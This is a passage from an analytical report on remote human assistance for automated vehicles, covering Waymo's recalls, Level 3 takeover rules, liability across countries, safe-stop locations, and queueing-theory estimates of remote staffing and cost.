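On 19 November Waymo filed a recall covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) notes that the last three came after a software update meant to keep cars away from closed lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. At the end of November it was still working on a permanent fix and keeping its cars off freeways.

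The public accounts of these incidents attribute the problem to the car and describe no role for remote staff. According to Waymo's notice for the earlier recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding some other hazard. Recall notices describe defects in vehicles, so they might leave out an agent's mistake, but nothing published so far points to one.

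If the software missed the closure, nothing would have triggered a request for help. Waymo's agents answer requests and don't watch the cars, so they would not have noticed the error. Koopman says many robotaxi incidents happen because the car doesn't detect that it needs help. In that case, more agents or a faster link would not have helped. Constant remote monitoring might have, but only if the person watching had spotted the cones in time.

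Waymo's other recall that day also concerned the car's own behaviour. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's hand signals until something blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had completed the software update for this recall on 6 November.

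### Are remote helpers drivers?

Koopman argues that remote agents are drivers, at least whenever their work involves moving the vehicle. His main example is an incident in San Francisco in which, by his account, a remote agent told a Waymo that a red traffic light was green. The car entered the junction, which led to a mishap involving a crossing vehicle that had the right of way. Nobody was seriously hurt. Koopman reasons that people would normally call whoever decided to run the red light the driver, and would blame that person for any harm that followed.

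Waymo maintains that its agents only advise. It says they don't follow a car through its journey and can't steer it, and that the automated driving system decides whether to use what they send. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme and confirmed that it followed the industry's guidelines on remote assistance. TÜV SÜD also examined whether the work met the definition of assistance rather than driving. The audit is useful evidence that agents don't secretly steer, but it can't settle this dispute, because Koopman disagrees with the definition.

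The red light and school bus incidents support Koopman's position. In both, the car moved because a person gave it false information, and its ability to refuse made no difference. SAE International counts watching for objects and signals as part of the driving task, so an agent who decides whether a light is red does a small part of that task for a few seconds, even if the car then works the pedals.

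His test is too broad, though. He suggests that anyone whose input directly causes a mishap is in some sense a driver, which would include a passenger who wrongly says the road is clear. The blackout fits Waymo's description better. The cars stayed put when agents fell behind, whereas a remotely driven car would have needed someone's attention the whole time it was moving. The freeway incidents are also evidence against treating the agents as drivers. A driver who failed to notice a row of cones would be negligent, but these agents had no duty to look and apparently received no request.

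An agent's effect on a car's safety depends on the question. If the agent suggests a path and overlooks a pedestrian, the car's sensors have a good chance of detecting the pedestrian. But if the agent misreports a signal that the car couldn't read, the car may be unable to check the answer. Companies and regulators could reasonably require more training, and perhaps a second opinion, for questions of this second kind, whatever they call the person who answers. Koopman describes a range of roles between driving and assisting, and he doesn't want remote workers blamed for every crash, especially when they work in another country. The company should bear most of the responsibility because it decides which questions its cars may send, how long an agent has to answer and what happens after a wrong reply.

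## What the rules require: warning times, safe stops and manual controls

Whether a remote agent counts as a driver matters most in law, because legislators attach duties and liability to the role. Their rules also show how far they were willing to rely on a person. Legislators who give a driver ten seconds to respond assume that most people can manage it, and they cover those who can't with a rule on what the car does next.

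### Ten seconds in a Level 3 car

Regulation 157, the international rule for Level 3 systems, came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty register. It applies only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The first version limited speed to 60 km/h. An amendment raised this to 130 km/h in January 2023, but only for vehicles that can change lanes by themselves during a safe stop. The regulation also covers lorries, though in the 2023 text only cars and vans may make ordinary lane changes, such as to overtake.

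Suppose a driver falls asleep at 130 km/h, and the manufacturer uses all the time that the United Nations text allows before each step.

| Stage | Time | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| The car still counts her last signs of availability | Up to 30 s | 1,080 m |
| The car warns her, without a takeover request yet | Up to 15 s | 540 m |
| The takeover request runs | At least 10 s | 360 m |
| The car brakes to a standstill at 4 metres per second squared | About 9 s | 160 m |

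The car travels just over 2 kilometres after her last signs of availability before it stops. The automated driving system steers and brakes throughout, so the delay does no harm unless something goes wrong in that minute. A manufacturer may design the system to respond sooner, for instance as soon as the camera detects closed eyes.

The takeover request must combine a visual signal with sound or vibration. Within 4 seconds it must become more insistent and include something the driver can feel, such as a brief jerk of the brakes. Meanwhile the car may slow down, but it must not stop unless the situation requires it.

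The ten seconds are the minimum time the car must normally wait after the request before it begins a safe stop. The hazard may be more or less than ten seconds away. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to wait ten seconds and still stop before the event. At 130 km/h that takes at least 520 metres. For an unexpected event, such as a load that has fallen off a lorry, the car issues the request when it detects the problem, which may be less than seven seconds away. The regulation therefore requires the car to stop by itself behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane, at any speed at which the system operates. If a driver takes 12 seconds to respond, the car should have slowed or stopped by then without crashing.

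The rules also set conditions for the system to release control. The driver must hold the wheel and either steer, brake or accelerate firmly enough to override the system, or show that she is attentive, for example by looking at the road or the mirrors. A reflex grip on the wheel is therefore not enough on its own, but the driver can take over by holding the wheel and looking at the road ahead, even if she has not yet checked the mirrors or the speedometer.

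The experiments support a ten-second warning for alert drivers, with a safe stop if they take longer to respond. Ten seconds looks short for tired drivers, since the German insurers recommend 12 to 15. Drivers who have been asleep need far longer. For them, the regulation relies on the availability check, but today's cars cannot reliably recognise sleep.

Ten seconds is a minimum, so a manufacturer can have the car wait longer before it begins the safe stop. Waiting 15 seconds would do little harm when the system is working properly and the road ahead is clear. After a severe failure, such as a loss of power, the car may begin the safe stop at once. It must still try to let the driver take over safely, but a tired driver may have very little time.

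### The new global regulation

On 24 June 2026 the UN vehicle forum adopted two texts with the same technical requirements, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT. One of them, Global Technical Regulation 26, suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. It binds manufacturers only once a country has written it into law. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), published by the US regulator NHTSA before the vote, says that a country that finds it cannot adopt the regulation into law must explain why in writing.

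UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve each type of vehicle before sale. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News had expected the new rules to enter into force about a month after the vote.

The new rules distinguish systems that need a person on board to take over from systems that don't. A system that needs one must check that the person is ready before it hands over, and must stop the vehicle if the person doesn't respond. The draft global regulation does not appear to replace the ten seconds in Regulation 157 with another figure. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, found no quantitative performance requirements in it. Instead, the manufacturer must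 argue in a documented "safety case" that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) confirm that the drafters relied more on safety management and monitoring than on pass/fail tests.

This flexibility suits the evidence in one respect, because a manufacturer could justify a longer warning for a tired driver than for an alert one, whereas a single number would apply to both. But someone has to check the manufacturer's argument. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, warned in its comments to the US regulator that without independent evaluation the safety case could become a documentation exercise, with the manufacturer alone deciding whether its vehicle is safe enough.

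Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council have already proposed tightening the handover rules, in papers from September and October 2026 summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. The vehicle would have to suspend films and games when a handover begins, as Regulation 157 already requires, and reduce its steering gradually as the driver takes over. The driver would have to be physically able to reach the controls, and if she wasn't properly engaged when the time ran out, the vehicle would have to stop. Another proposal would let a car tell the driver to get ready without starting the formal handover, which would make staged warnings easier to introduce.

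The rules for remote operation are less settled. A British paper from October 2026 divides remote operation into disabling the system, observing a fleet, assisting and driving. It proposes agreeing on these categories and their definitions first, and perhaps later adding requirements for what a vehicle does when expected remote help doesn't arrive, as happened during San Francisco's blackout.

### Who must step in, and who is liable

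The UN regulations set conditions for approving vehicles, while national and local laws determine who must be available during a trip and who is legally responsible for a crash.

| Place and type of vehicle | Who must be able to intervene | How fast | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, with a user in charge | The person on board, on request | Within a transition period; no figure in the Act | The authorised company for the system's driving, the user after the transition period |
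| Britain, without one | A licensed operator | No figure in the Act | The authorised company or the operator, depending on what failed |
| Germany, Level 4 | A remote "technical supervisor", on request | No fixed time; the vehicle can stop and wait | The vehicle's keeper, regardless of fault |
| Germany, remote driving | A remote driver, continuously | At once | The keeper, and the remote driver if at fault |
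| California, driverless | A remote operator whom police can reach | Two minutes to direct vehicles away from an emergency area | The manufacturer receives notices of traffic violations |
| China, driverless taxis | A remote safety officer | No national figure | Depends on local rules; in Shenzhen, the owner or manager first |

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, passed in May 2024, gives the "user in charge" immunity from prosecution for the way the car drives while the system is on. Users lose that immunity if they ignore a takeover request until the transition period ends, but the vehicle must still handle their failure to respond safely. When nobody on board has this role, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and deal with problems such as a breakdown. After a crash, the insurer compensates the victims first and can then claim against the company responsible. As of June 2025, the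 government planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

German law relies less on quick human action. Legislation in 2021 created the role of technical supervisor, which Shi and colleagues call a remote assistant. The supervisor may approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes or suggest another, but need not watch continuously. The vehicle must check any manoeuvre the supervisor suggests and reject it if it would endanger anyone. After a safe stop, the supervisor must investigate why the vehicle stopped and whether the stop was necessary before the vehicle drives on. Since December 2025, a separate ordinance has allowed remote driving on public roads for a five-year trial period.

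California's rules focus on whether emergency services can reach someone. A 2024 state law, effective July 2026, requires driverless vehicles to have a two-way voice link between emergency workers and a remote operator. Police can also send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless vehicle breaks a traffic rule. Draft rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles published in 2025 would add training and licensing requirements for remote staff and a 30-second limit for answering emergency workers' calls. Neither the law nor the draft rules set the number of vehicles per operator.

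China's national guidelines from December 2023 let fully automated taxis run without staff on board in designated areas if the city government agrees and there is at least one remote safety officer for every three vehicles. At that ratio, Waymo would have needed 1,000 people for its 3,000 cars if all of them were on the road, compared with the 70 it had on duty. The comparison is unfair if Waymo's agents answer questions while Chinese officers watch the road. But if the officers have to watch constantly, one for every three vehicles is little reassurance. In January 2026 China's representative told a UN working party that China's national regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detail.

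The United States has no comparable federal rule. In July 2026 NHTSA began consulting on voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on remote assistance. Comments are due by July 2027.

The rules rely most on human attention for the systems with the least automation. UN rules for hands-off Level 2 systems require the driver to stay "visually engaged", and the driver is legally responsible for everything the car does. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, the European Transport Safety Council calls it "a recipe for disaster" to expect someone to monitor a machine for long periods and then intervene in a split second. The sleepiness experiments and the BlueCruise crashes support that criticism. A Level 2 driver may get no warning, whereas a Level 3 driver gets at least ten seconds' notice in normal operation.

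### How a vehicle chooses where to stop

A vehicle that has to stop on a motorway can do so in several places, but reaching the safer ones requires more of its equipment to be working.

| Stopping place | What the vehicle needs | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Its own lane | Brakes and enough steering to stay in lane | Fast traffic arrives from behind |
| The slowest lane | Working steering and sensors to the side and rear | Traffic still arrives, usually more slowly |
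| The hard shoulder | The same, and a clear shoulder | Passing traffic is close, and emergency vehicles may need the space |
| An exit or service area | Almost all its driving functions, for a minute or more | Another fault may occur on the way |

Regulation 157 requires manufacturers to aim for the stopping place with the lowest achievable risk, given the traffic, the weather and whatever has failed. A car that has lost one of several overlapping sensors may be able to drive on, but one that is losing its brakes should stop while it can. An exit 2 kilometres away takes 90 seconds to reach at 80 km/h, whereas a car braking from 130 km/h can stop in its lane in 9 seconds. The manufacturer has to weigh driving to the exit with a damaged system against standing in live traffic, which could last much longer.

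To reach the shoulder, the car must check for vehicles approaching in each lane it has to cross. If it detects none, it must still allow for one just beyond the range of its rear sensors, travelling at 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. On the shoulder, it allows for a vehicle approaching at 80 km/h or at 40 km/h above the car's own speed, whichever is lower. The car may force a vehicle behind to brake slightly harder than in an ordinary lane change. It generally waits 3 seconds before starting to change lanes, unless the shoulder is about to end, and it signals with its indicator instead of the hazard lights. If the shoulder is too narrow, the car may stop with its wheels on the lane marking.

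Once the car has stopped, the system switches off and the hazard lights stay on. The car may not move again without manual input, and nobody can reactivate the system until the engine is restarted. These rules prevent a faulty system from driving off again, but they also leave the car where it stopped if the driver has fainted.

The new global rules have prompted arguments about how good a stopping place must be. In *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the engineering body SAE objected to draft guidance suggesting that one class of system could meet a lower standard than the other. It proposed that all vehicles leaving their operating conditions should aim to stop in a safe and lawful place, whether or not they rely on a person on board. That seems right, because a stopped vehicle is the same obstacle to the traffic behind it in either case.

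### When stopping is the danger

A car stopped on a fast road is safe only if every approaching driver notices it, as the San Antonio crash showed. In a city, collisions are less severe, but a stopped car can block people who urgently need to get through.

Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, collected 11 reports of problems caused by stopped automated vehicles, mostly robotaxis in San Francisco and Austin. In March 2026, a robotaxi stopped in the road near a shooting in Austin obstructed an ambulance crew. The shooting killed three people and put 14 in hospital, but the paper gives no evidence that the delay worsened anyone's injuries. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and couldn't move out of the way. During a storm in Austin, several cars pulled over as intended, but some partly blocked traffic,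 including on a ramp, and police officers moved them by hand.

Pulling over can also be the wrong choice. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran her over and stopped. Its software had misjudged the collision, so the car moved again to pull out of traffic and dragged her. Cruise recalled the software the following month. Tandon and colleagues attribute the further harm to the sudden stop, but the car would have done less harm by staying in its lane, even though that is usually the least desirable place to stop. A vehicle therefore needs to detect what it has hit, and whether anyone is underneath, before it moves to a better place.

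These cases show how safe stops fail but not how often. Tandon and colleagues took them from news reports and public hearings, and some involve vehicles that failed to stop, such as one that drove through an emergency scene. They describe the collection as a small sample and attribute the lack of better data to inconsistent reporting. The new UN rules may not provide that data. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on the reporting annex, notes that manufacturers must report a failure to reach a safe state, but not a completed stop in an unsafe place, which the regulation doesn't define. A robotaxi that halted as designed in front of an ambulance might therefore never appear in the statistics. Consumer Reports asked for crash reports to include whether the vehicle requested a takeover, began a safe stop or used remote help, along with the distance driven. Those details would help explain crashes,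 but regulators would also need reports of obstructive stops that didn't involve a crash.

Tandon and colleagues' remedy is for vehicles to understand police officers and road workers. They cite a gesture-recognition system that, under controlled conditions, was right almost 97 per cent of the time and took about 0.6 seconds to decide. Smoke, darkness and partly hidden officers would make the task harder, and the vehicle must also judge whether the person waving has any authority. Until such software is dependable, emergency workers need a person who can move the vehicle promptly, by instructing it remotely or getting in.

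### Steering wheels and pedals

Getting into the vehicle helps only if it has a steering control. A Level 3 car always has one, because Regulation 157 requires the driver to hold it to take over. Vehicles that never need a driver could omit the steering control, but many older safety rules were written for vehicles that have one.

By June 2026, expert groups at the UN forum had submitted 92 amendment proposals covering 88 regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Many of the changes are to wording. One proposal, for example, replaces "driver" with "occupant" in a rule on injuries from the steering mechanism. In the European Union, an approval regulation on EUR-Lex exempts fully automated vehicles from the requirement to monitor a driver's availability.

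The US federal brake standard for cars has long required a foot-operated control, though no federal standard explicitly requires a steering wheel. In 2022 NHTSA rewrote its crash-protection standards so that vehicles without manual controls could meet them. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* describes its research since then on how 81 standards apply to new designs. Manufacturers that can't comply may apply for an exemption, normally for up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Nuro obtained one in 2020 for a small delivery vehicle with no room for people. In 2025 Zoox received a separate exemption to demonstrate its robotaxi, which has seats but no wheel or pedals. Consumer Reports wants exemptions to stay limited and opposes replacing compliance with a broad finding of "overall safety".

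Removing the controls prevents a passenger from taking over at the wrong moment. Someone who wakes at 100 km/h, sees a lorry close alongside and pulls the wheel could cause a crash that the system would have avoided. Regulation 157 requires steering input to pass a threshold of force and duration before it overrides the system, and allows the system to suppress dangerous inputs, but software can misjudge both. Removing the controls also means that nobody on board needs to be sober, awake or licensed.

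The drawback of removing manual controls is that nobody can drive the vehicle away by hand. The Austin officers could clear the road after the storm because the cars still had steering wheels. If a vehicle has no controls and can't be driven remotely, advice may get it moving again, but after a serious fault the only option is a recovery truck. That is a nuisance in a side street and much worse when a loaded lorry is blocking a motorway lane. It would be reasonable to allow the wheel to be removed only if an authorised person could still move the vehicle at walking pace, for example with a plug-in controller or a speed-limited remote link. Either would need protection against misuse, and neither would help if the brakes had locked.

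## How many remote staff a fleet needs

Several vehicles can share one remote worker if they rarely need help at the same time. The number of workers a company needs on duty depends on how often its vehicles request help, how long each request takes to handle and how long a vehicle can safely wait. The company can estimate that number from these factors using queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, which call centres use to decide how many people should answer the phones.

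### From requests to workers

The arrival rate is the number of requests per hour, and the handling time is how long a worker spends on each one. Together they give the load, which is the average number of workers busy at once:

load = arrival rate × handling time

Suppose 1,000 vehicles are on the road, each sends a request every two hours on average, and a worker takes one minute to answer. The fleet then sends 500 requests per hour, which keep 500 × 1/60, or about 8.3, workers busy on average.

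Nine workers could answer every request eventually, but three requests might arrive in one minute and fifteen in the next. The Erlang C formula, named after the Danish engineer who published it in 1917, gives the share that must wait. Goodall (2020), in *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*, applied it to driverless fleets. For a load of *a* and *m* workers on duty:

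chance of waiting = B / (A + B)

A = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(m−1)/(m−1)!

B = (a^m/m!) × m/(m − a)

The exclamation mark means the product of all whole numbers from 1 up to the one shown, so 4! is 1 × 2 × 3 × 4. Each term of A is the relative likelihood of a given number of requests being in progress, from zero to one fewer than the number of workers. B is the relative likelihood that every worker is busy, regardless of how many requests are waiting. With a load of 1 and two workers, A is 1 + 1 = 2 and B is ½ × 2 = 1, so one request in three has to wait. The formula works only if the number of workers is greater than the load, because otherwise the line keeps growing.

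For the fleet of 1,000 vehicles, it gives these results:

| Workers on duty | Requests that wait | Average wait for those requests |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 76% | 90 s |
| 10 | 49% | 36 s |
| 12 | 18% | 16 s |
| 14 | 5% | 11 s |
| 16 | 1% | 8 s |

Eleven workers would meet the usual call-centre target, which Goodall gives as answering 80 per cent of calls within 20 seconds. A company whose cars wait in traffic lanes would probably want at least 14. Real waits may be shorter than the formula predicts, because cars often resolve a request themselves before anyone answers.

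The company needs 56 employees to keep 14 remote workers on duty day and night if they follow Goodall's pattern of 12-hour shifts, four days on and four days off. It needs about 64 if each worker also takes a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes, as at May Mobility.

### Why large fleets need fewer workers per vehicle

With ten times as many vehicles, the load is 83 and the company needs about 100 workers on duty, not 140. The random peaks and lulls of a large fleet partly cancel out, so the number of spare workers grows only with the square root of the load:

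workers ≈ load + k × √load

If 5 per cent of requests may wait, *k* is about 2 for most fleets. The table uses the same request rate and handling time throughout.

| Vehicles | Load | Workers on duty | Vehicles per operator | Time each worker is busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8 | 3 | 33 | 28% |
| 1,000 | 8.3 | 14 | 71 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 100 | 100 | 83% |
| 100,000 | 833 | about 885 | 113 | 94% |

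However large the fleet grows, it can't exceed 120 vehicles per operator, because at that point every worker would be busy all the time.

A company loses part of this saving if it divides its staff into specialised teams. Splitting the 14 workers into two teams of seven, each qualified for half of the requests, raises the share of requests that wait from 5 to 16 per cent, because one team may be overloaded while the other is idle.

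Large pools are also easier to overwhelm. If requests rise by 10 per cent, the load on the team of 14 goes from 8.3 to 9.2, which it can easily handle, but the load on the team of 885 goes from 833 to 917, which is more than it can answer. A company that runs a large pool this efficiently therefore needs another plan for busy days.

### One calculation for the whole United States

Goodall used the formula to estimate how many remote workers the United States would need if every vehicle drove itself. He had no data on requests for help, so he used the disengagements that companies report to California. In 2018 Waymo reported one every 17,847 kilometres, or every 397 hours at the average US speed of 45 km/h. He estimated that 25.3 million vehicles are on the road in the busiest hour of a Friday. At five minutes per request, they would keep an average of about 5,300 workers busy at once.

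He also required that the chance of a vehicle needing help when no worker is free not exceed the chance that an airline pilot becomes incapacitated, about 2.3 in 10 million per hour. Even with this strict limit, the formula adds fewer than 300 spare workers to the day shift. Including the night shift and days off, the total is 19,072 employees, less than 1 per cent of the 4.4 million people who then drove for a living in the United States.

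The strictness of the limit hardly affects the number of staff needed. When Goodall tightened it from one in 100 to one in a billion, staffing rose by only 6.3 per cent. In his results, the request rate and handling time affect staffing far more.

| Time between requests | 1 minute each | 5 minutes each | 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.4 million | 7.2 million | 14.4 million |
| 44 hours (Waymo's 2017 disengagement rate) | 34,126 | 166,328 | 330,628 |
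| 397 hours (Waymo's 2018 rate) | 4,074 | 19,072 | 37,538 |

The figure of 19,072 is better read as a calculation from 2018 data than as a forecast. Goodall acknowledges that a disengagement is not the same as a request for help, and that future vehicles may request help more often. In 2023 Cruise's robotaxis had remote sessions over 2,000 times as often as he assumed. If all 25.3 million vehicles needed assistance 2 to 4 per cent of the time, as Cruise's did, between 500,000 and a million workers would be busy at the peak. Most American driving is easier than driving in San Francisco, so the true figure would probably be lower, but it could still be far above Goodall's.

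### When many vehicles need help at once

Erlang C applies when vehicles send requests independently, but a single power cut can prompt hundreds of requests. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2020), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, studied requests that arrive in batches. In their system, one car's request creates many tasks because software simulates possible versions of the next few moments and a different worker advises on each. But they note that rapid bursts of separate requests can closely resemble batches, so their analysis should apply roughly to a power cut too.

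Daw and colleagues prove that as batches become large, the backlog divided by the batch size behaves like water in a reservoir, which jumps after each rainfall and then drains. If every batch doubles in size, the company needs twice the staff to keep the same risk of overflow. If batches become more frequent instead, staffing needs grow more slowly than the number of batches. By their calculation, the Los Angeles area has 2.1 times as much driving as Minneapolis but needs only 1.8 times the staff for batches of the same size.

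The table uses an approximation from their paper to show the effect on spare staff. It assumes 500 events an hour, one minute per answer and the same safety margin as for the fleet of 10,000 vehicles.

| Requests per event | Load | Spare workers if requests arrive singly | Spare workers if each event's requests arrive together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83 | 17 | 39 |
| 100 | 833 | 53 | 375 |
| 1,000 | 8,333 | 167 | 3,730 |

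This result means that the number of spare staff a robotaxi company needs depends on where its fleet grows. If the company puts ten times as many cars in one city, each power cut there affects about ten times as many of them, and the spare staff must grow in proportion. If it adds the cars in distant cities, power cuts affect the fleet more often, but each one affects no more cars than before, so sharing workers across cities still reduces the number of staff needed.

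Goodall also tested a mild surge by adding a million vehicles to the national peak, as if people were fleeing an attack. During the night shift, 57 per cent of requests would have to wait, with an average delay of 8 seconds. But he assumed that each vehicle would ask for help no more often than usual, whereas in San Francisco's blackout the same cars sent far more requests. Goodall's later paper, *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024), considers a city where every car needs a remote driver at once. He estimates that 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at any moment, almost eight times his 19,072 workers for the entire country, most of whom would be off duty.

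Suppose a power cut affects 300 of the 1,000 cars in the first example, and each car asks about a dark traffic signal every three minutes. The cars would send 100 requests a minute to 14 workers who can answer only 14 a minute. Even if the workers ignored the rest of the fleet, each car would wait about 18 minutes at every signal. To keep the share of delayed requests at about 5 per cent, the company would need roughly 127 workers on duty, nine times the usual number.

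If the cars could instead handle 98 of every 100 dark signals by themselves, the power cut would add only two requests a minute. The usual 14 workers could cope, though about one request in five would have to wait, for an average of 16 seconds. Reducing the number of requests is the better way to prepare for power cuts, because no company is likely to keep 113 extra people on duty for an event that lasts a few hours a year.

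A car that requests help less often may take more risks, so it would be safer to remove duplicate requests first. Once one worker has confirmed that a traffic signal is dark, the company can send that information to every car approaching the signal, much as Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out.

### Supervising only the dangerous moments

A company may want remote staff to watch its vehicles as well as respond to requests for help. The share of time each vehicle needs a person limits how many vehicles one operator can handle, and overlapping requests lower that limit further.

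| What the person does | Share of the vehicle's time | Most vehicles per operator |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a one-minute request every two hours | 0.8% | 120 |
| Assists as often as Cruise's staff did in 2023 | 2–4% | 25–50 |
| Supervises one merge per motorway trip | 5.6% | 18 |
| Drives a lorry that spends half its working day loading and unloading | 50% | 2 |
| Watches constantly | 100% | 1 |

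The figure for merges comes from *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (Hickert, Li and Wu, 2021), which assumes that an 18-minute motorway trip includes one merge and that a supervisor spends one minute on that merge.

A car about to merge can't wait in line for a supervisor. Hickert and colleagues therefore use Erlang's loss formula, which gives the chance that a request finds everyone busy and goes unanswered:

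chance of no supervisor = (a^m/m!) / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^m/m!)

With a load of 8.3 and 14 supervisors, about one merge in 45 would go unsupervised. That is a poor result for a safety measure, even though an unsupervised merge would not necessarily end in a crash.

The 2021 paper reduces the load by skipping merges that cannot lead to a collision. Software calculates the farthest that each vehicle could travel in the next few seconds if it accelerated as hard as possible:

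distance = speed × time + ½ × acceleration × time²

It calls a supervisor only if both the merging car and a vehicle on the motorway could reach the merge point in that time. Automated cars on the motorway can reduce the load further by sharing their planned paths and making room. When 30 per cent of vehicles are automated and cooperate, a team of supervisors covers 99.9999 per cent of the merges that need a supervisor, compared with just over 90 per cent for the same team without cooperation. As with the dark signals, preventing requests achieves more than adding staff. The calculation uses a simplified circular road with one lane, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

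Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024) tested the idea on more realistic traffic in *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*. They used road-sensor data to simulate one Wednesday in 2018 at 1,097 motorway merge points in three California counties. The table shows the largest number of supervisors needed at any one time in Los Angeles County.

| Share of vehicles that are automated | One supervisor per vehicle | Risky merges only | Risky merges only, with cooperating vehicles |
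|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5,067 | 32 | 25 |
| 50% | 10,181 | 48 | 36 |
| 75% | 15,329 | 67 | 38 |

In all three counties, supervising only the risky merges of cooperating vehicles cut the number of supervisors by more than 99 per cent. Combining the counties' teams reduced it further, especially when the required reliability was very high. When 25 per cent of vehicles were automated and did not cooperate, Los Angeles needed 32 supervisors at the peak but only 8 on average.

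These staffing figures are probably too low. The 2024 simulation calls a supervisor when a conflict is possible within five seconds. Hickert and colleagues justify this threshold partly with average takeover times for drivers on board, and partly with Cruise's record of answering 98 per cent of remote sessions within three seconds. But after answering, a supervisor still has to work out where the surrounding cars are, which took people 7 to 12 seconds in the experiment by Lu and colleagues. Because the simulation assumes maximum acceleration, a supervisor would usually have more than five seconds, but could not rely on having enough time.

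Merge points are on the map, so the company could connect the supervisor earlier, but each task would then take longer and the load would rise in proportion.

### Sharing remote drivers

If people drive every trip remotely, a company needs fewer drivers than vehicles only when some vehicles are parked, loading or waiting for customers. The University of Minnesota's *Could remote drivers be the future of ride-hailing?* describes a possible taxi service in which the company matches a customer with a vehicle and a remote driver, who drives to the pick-up point and then to the destination. Afterwards the driver can take over any other vehicle, wherever it is.

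*Human in the Loop Automation* (Benjaafar, Wang and Yang, 2025) shows mathematically that a ride service with remote drivers can sometimes carry more customers with fewer drivers. In an invented example, a busy service has 100 cars and 100 drivers. When a customer calls, the only free car may be 15 minutes away, so a 15-minute ride occupies a driver for half an hour, and the service completes 200 rides an hour. With 80 drivers, at least 20 cars are always idle around the city, and the nearest might be 5 minutes away. Each ride then takes 20 minutes of a driver's time, and the service completes 240 an hour. This advantage appears only when demand is high relative to the number of cars. When demand is low, the company can cut drivers because many would otherwise be idle.

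Madadi, Nadi and colleagues (2023), in *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations*, simulated lorry deliveries in the Dutch province of South Holland. An average delivery round lasted 7.4 hours, but the lorry was on the road for only 3.7 of them. Remote drivers rested for 45 minutes after 4.5 hours of driving and needed up to three minutes to take over a lorry. The results for a nine-hour shift that began at midnight or 5 a.m. were roughly as follows.

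| Remote drivers per lorry | Vehicles per operator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.7 | Almost no delay |
| 0.5 | 2 | Average waits of 4 to 10 minutes |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | Average waits of 85 minutes each time a lorry queued |

With 0.3 drivers per lorry, the day's work took 86 per cent longer. The lorries tended to need drivers at the same times, so one driver could not cover many lorries.

Over 24 hours, demand was more evenly spread, and 250 remote drivers could handle 800 lorries with average waits of 4 to 12 minutes. Madadi and colleagues put the labour saving at 67 per cent, which looks too high. At 3.7 hours of driving per round, 800 lorries need about 3,000 hours of driving a day, or nearly 12 hours from each of the 250 drivers. The 250 are better understood as desks that the company would have to staff in several shifts.

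## What it costs to keep a human available

The premium for a human is the extra cost per mile of keeping someone able to intervene, compared with running the same vehicle without that ability. It includes wages, equipment that only a human needs, and whatever the arrangement stops people and vehicles from doing. No single published figure covers private cars, robotaxis and lorries, but fleet records, job advertisements, option prices and regulators' estimates supply most of the parts. Where a company pays someone to stand by, labour is usually the largest part:

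labour cost per mile = hourly cost of a worker / (vehicles per operator × miles each vehicle covers in an hour)

For example, a worker who costs $30 an hour and supports 20 cars, each averaging 15 mph (24 km/h), adds 10 cents a mile.

### Remote help at about 9 cents a mile

Waymo does not disclose its number of requests, but the figures it published in February 2026 are enough to estimate the cost of its agents. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. The fleet drove about 4 million miles and completed about 400,000 trips a week, so each trip took about 1.8 minutes of labour and each mile about 11 seconds. At an assumed $30 an hour, that labour costs about $353,000 a week, which is 9 cents a mile or 88 cents a trip.

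Employers advertise wages close to that assumption. Uber's *AV Remote Assistance Specialist*, an advertisement for a job in Phoenix, lists a base rate of $25.90 an hour, plus benefits and a bonus scheme. May Mobility's *Remote Assistance Specialist* (2026) lists $55,000 to $70,000 a year, or about $26 to $34 an hour for a 40-hour week, but the job includes some coaching and team leading.

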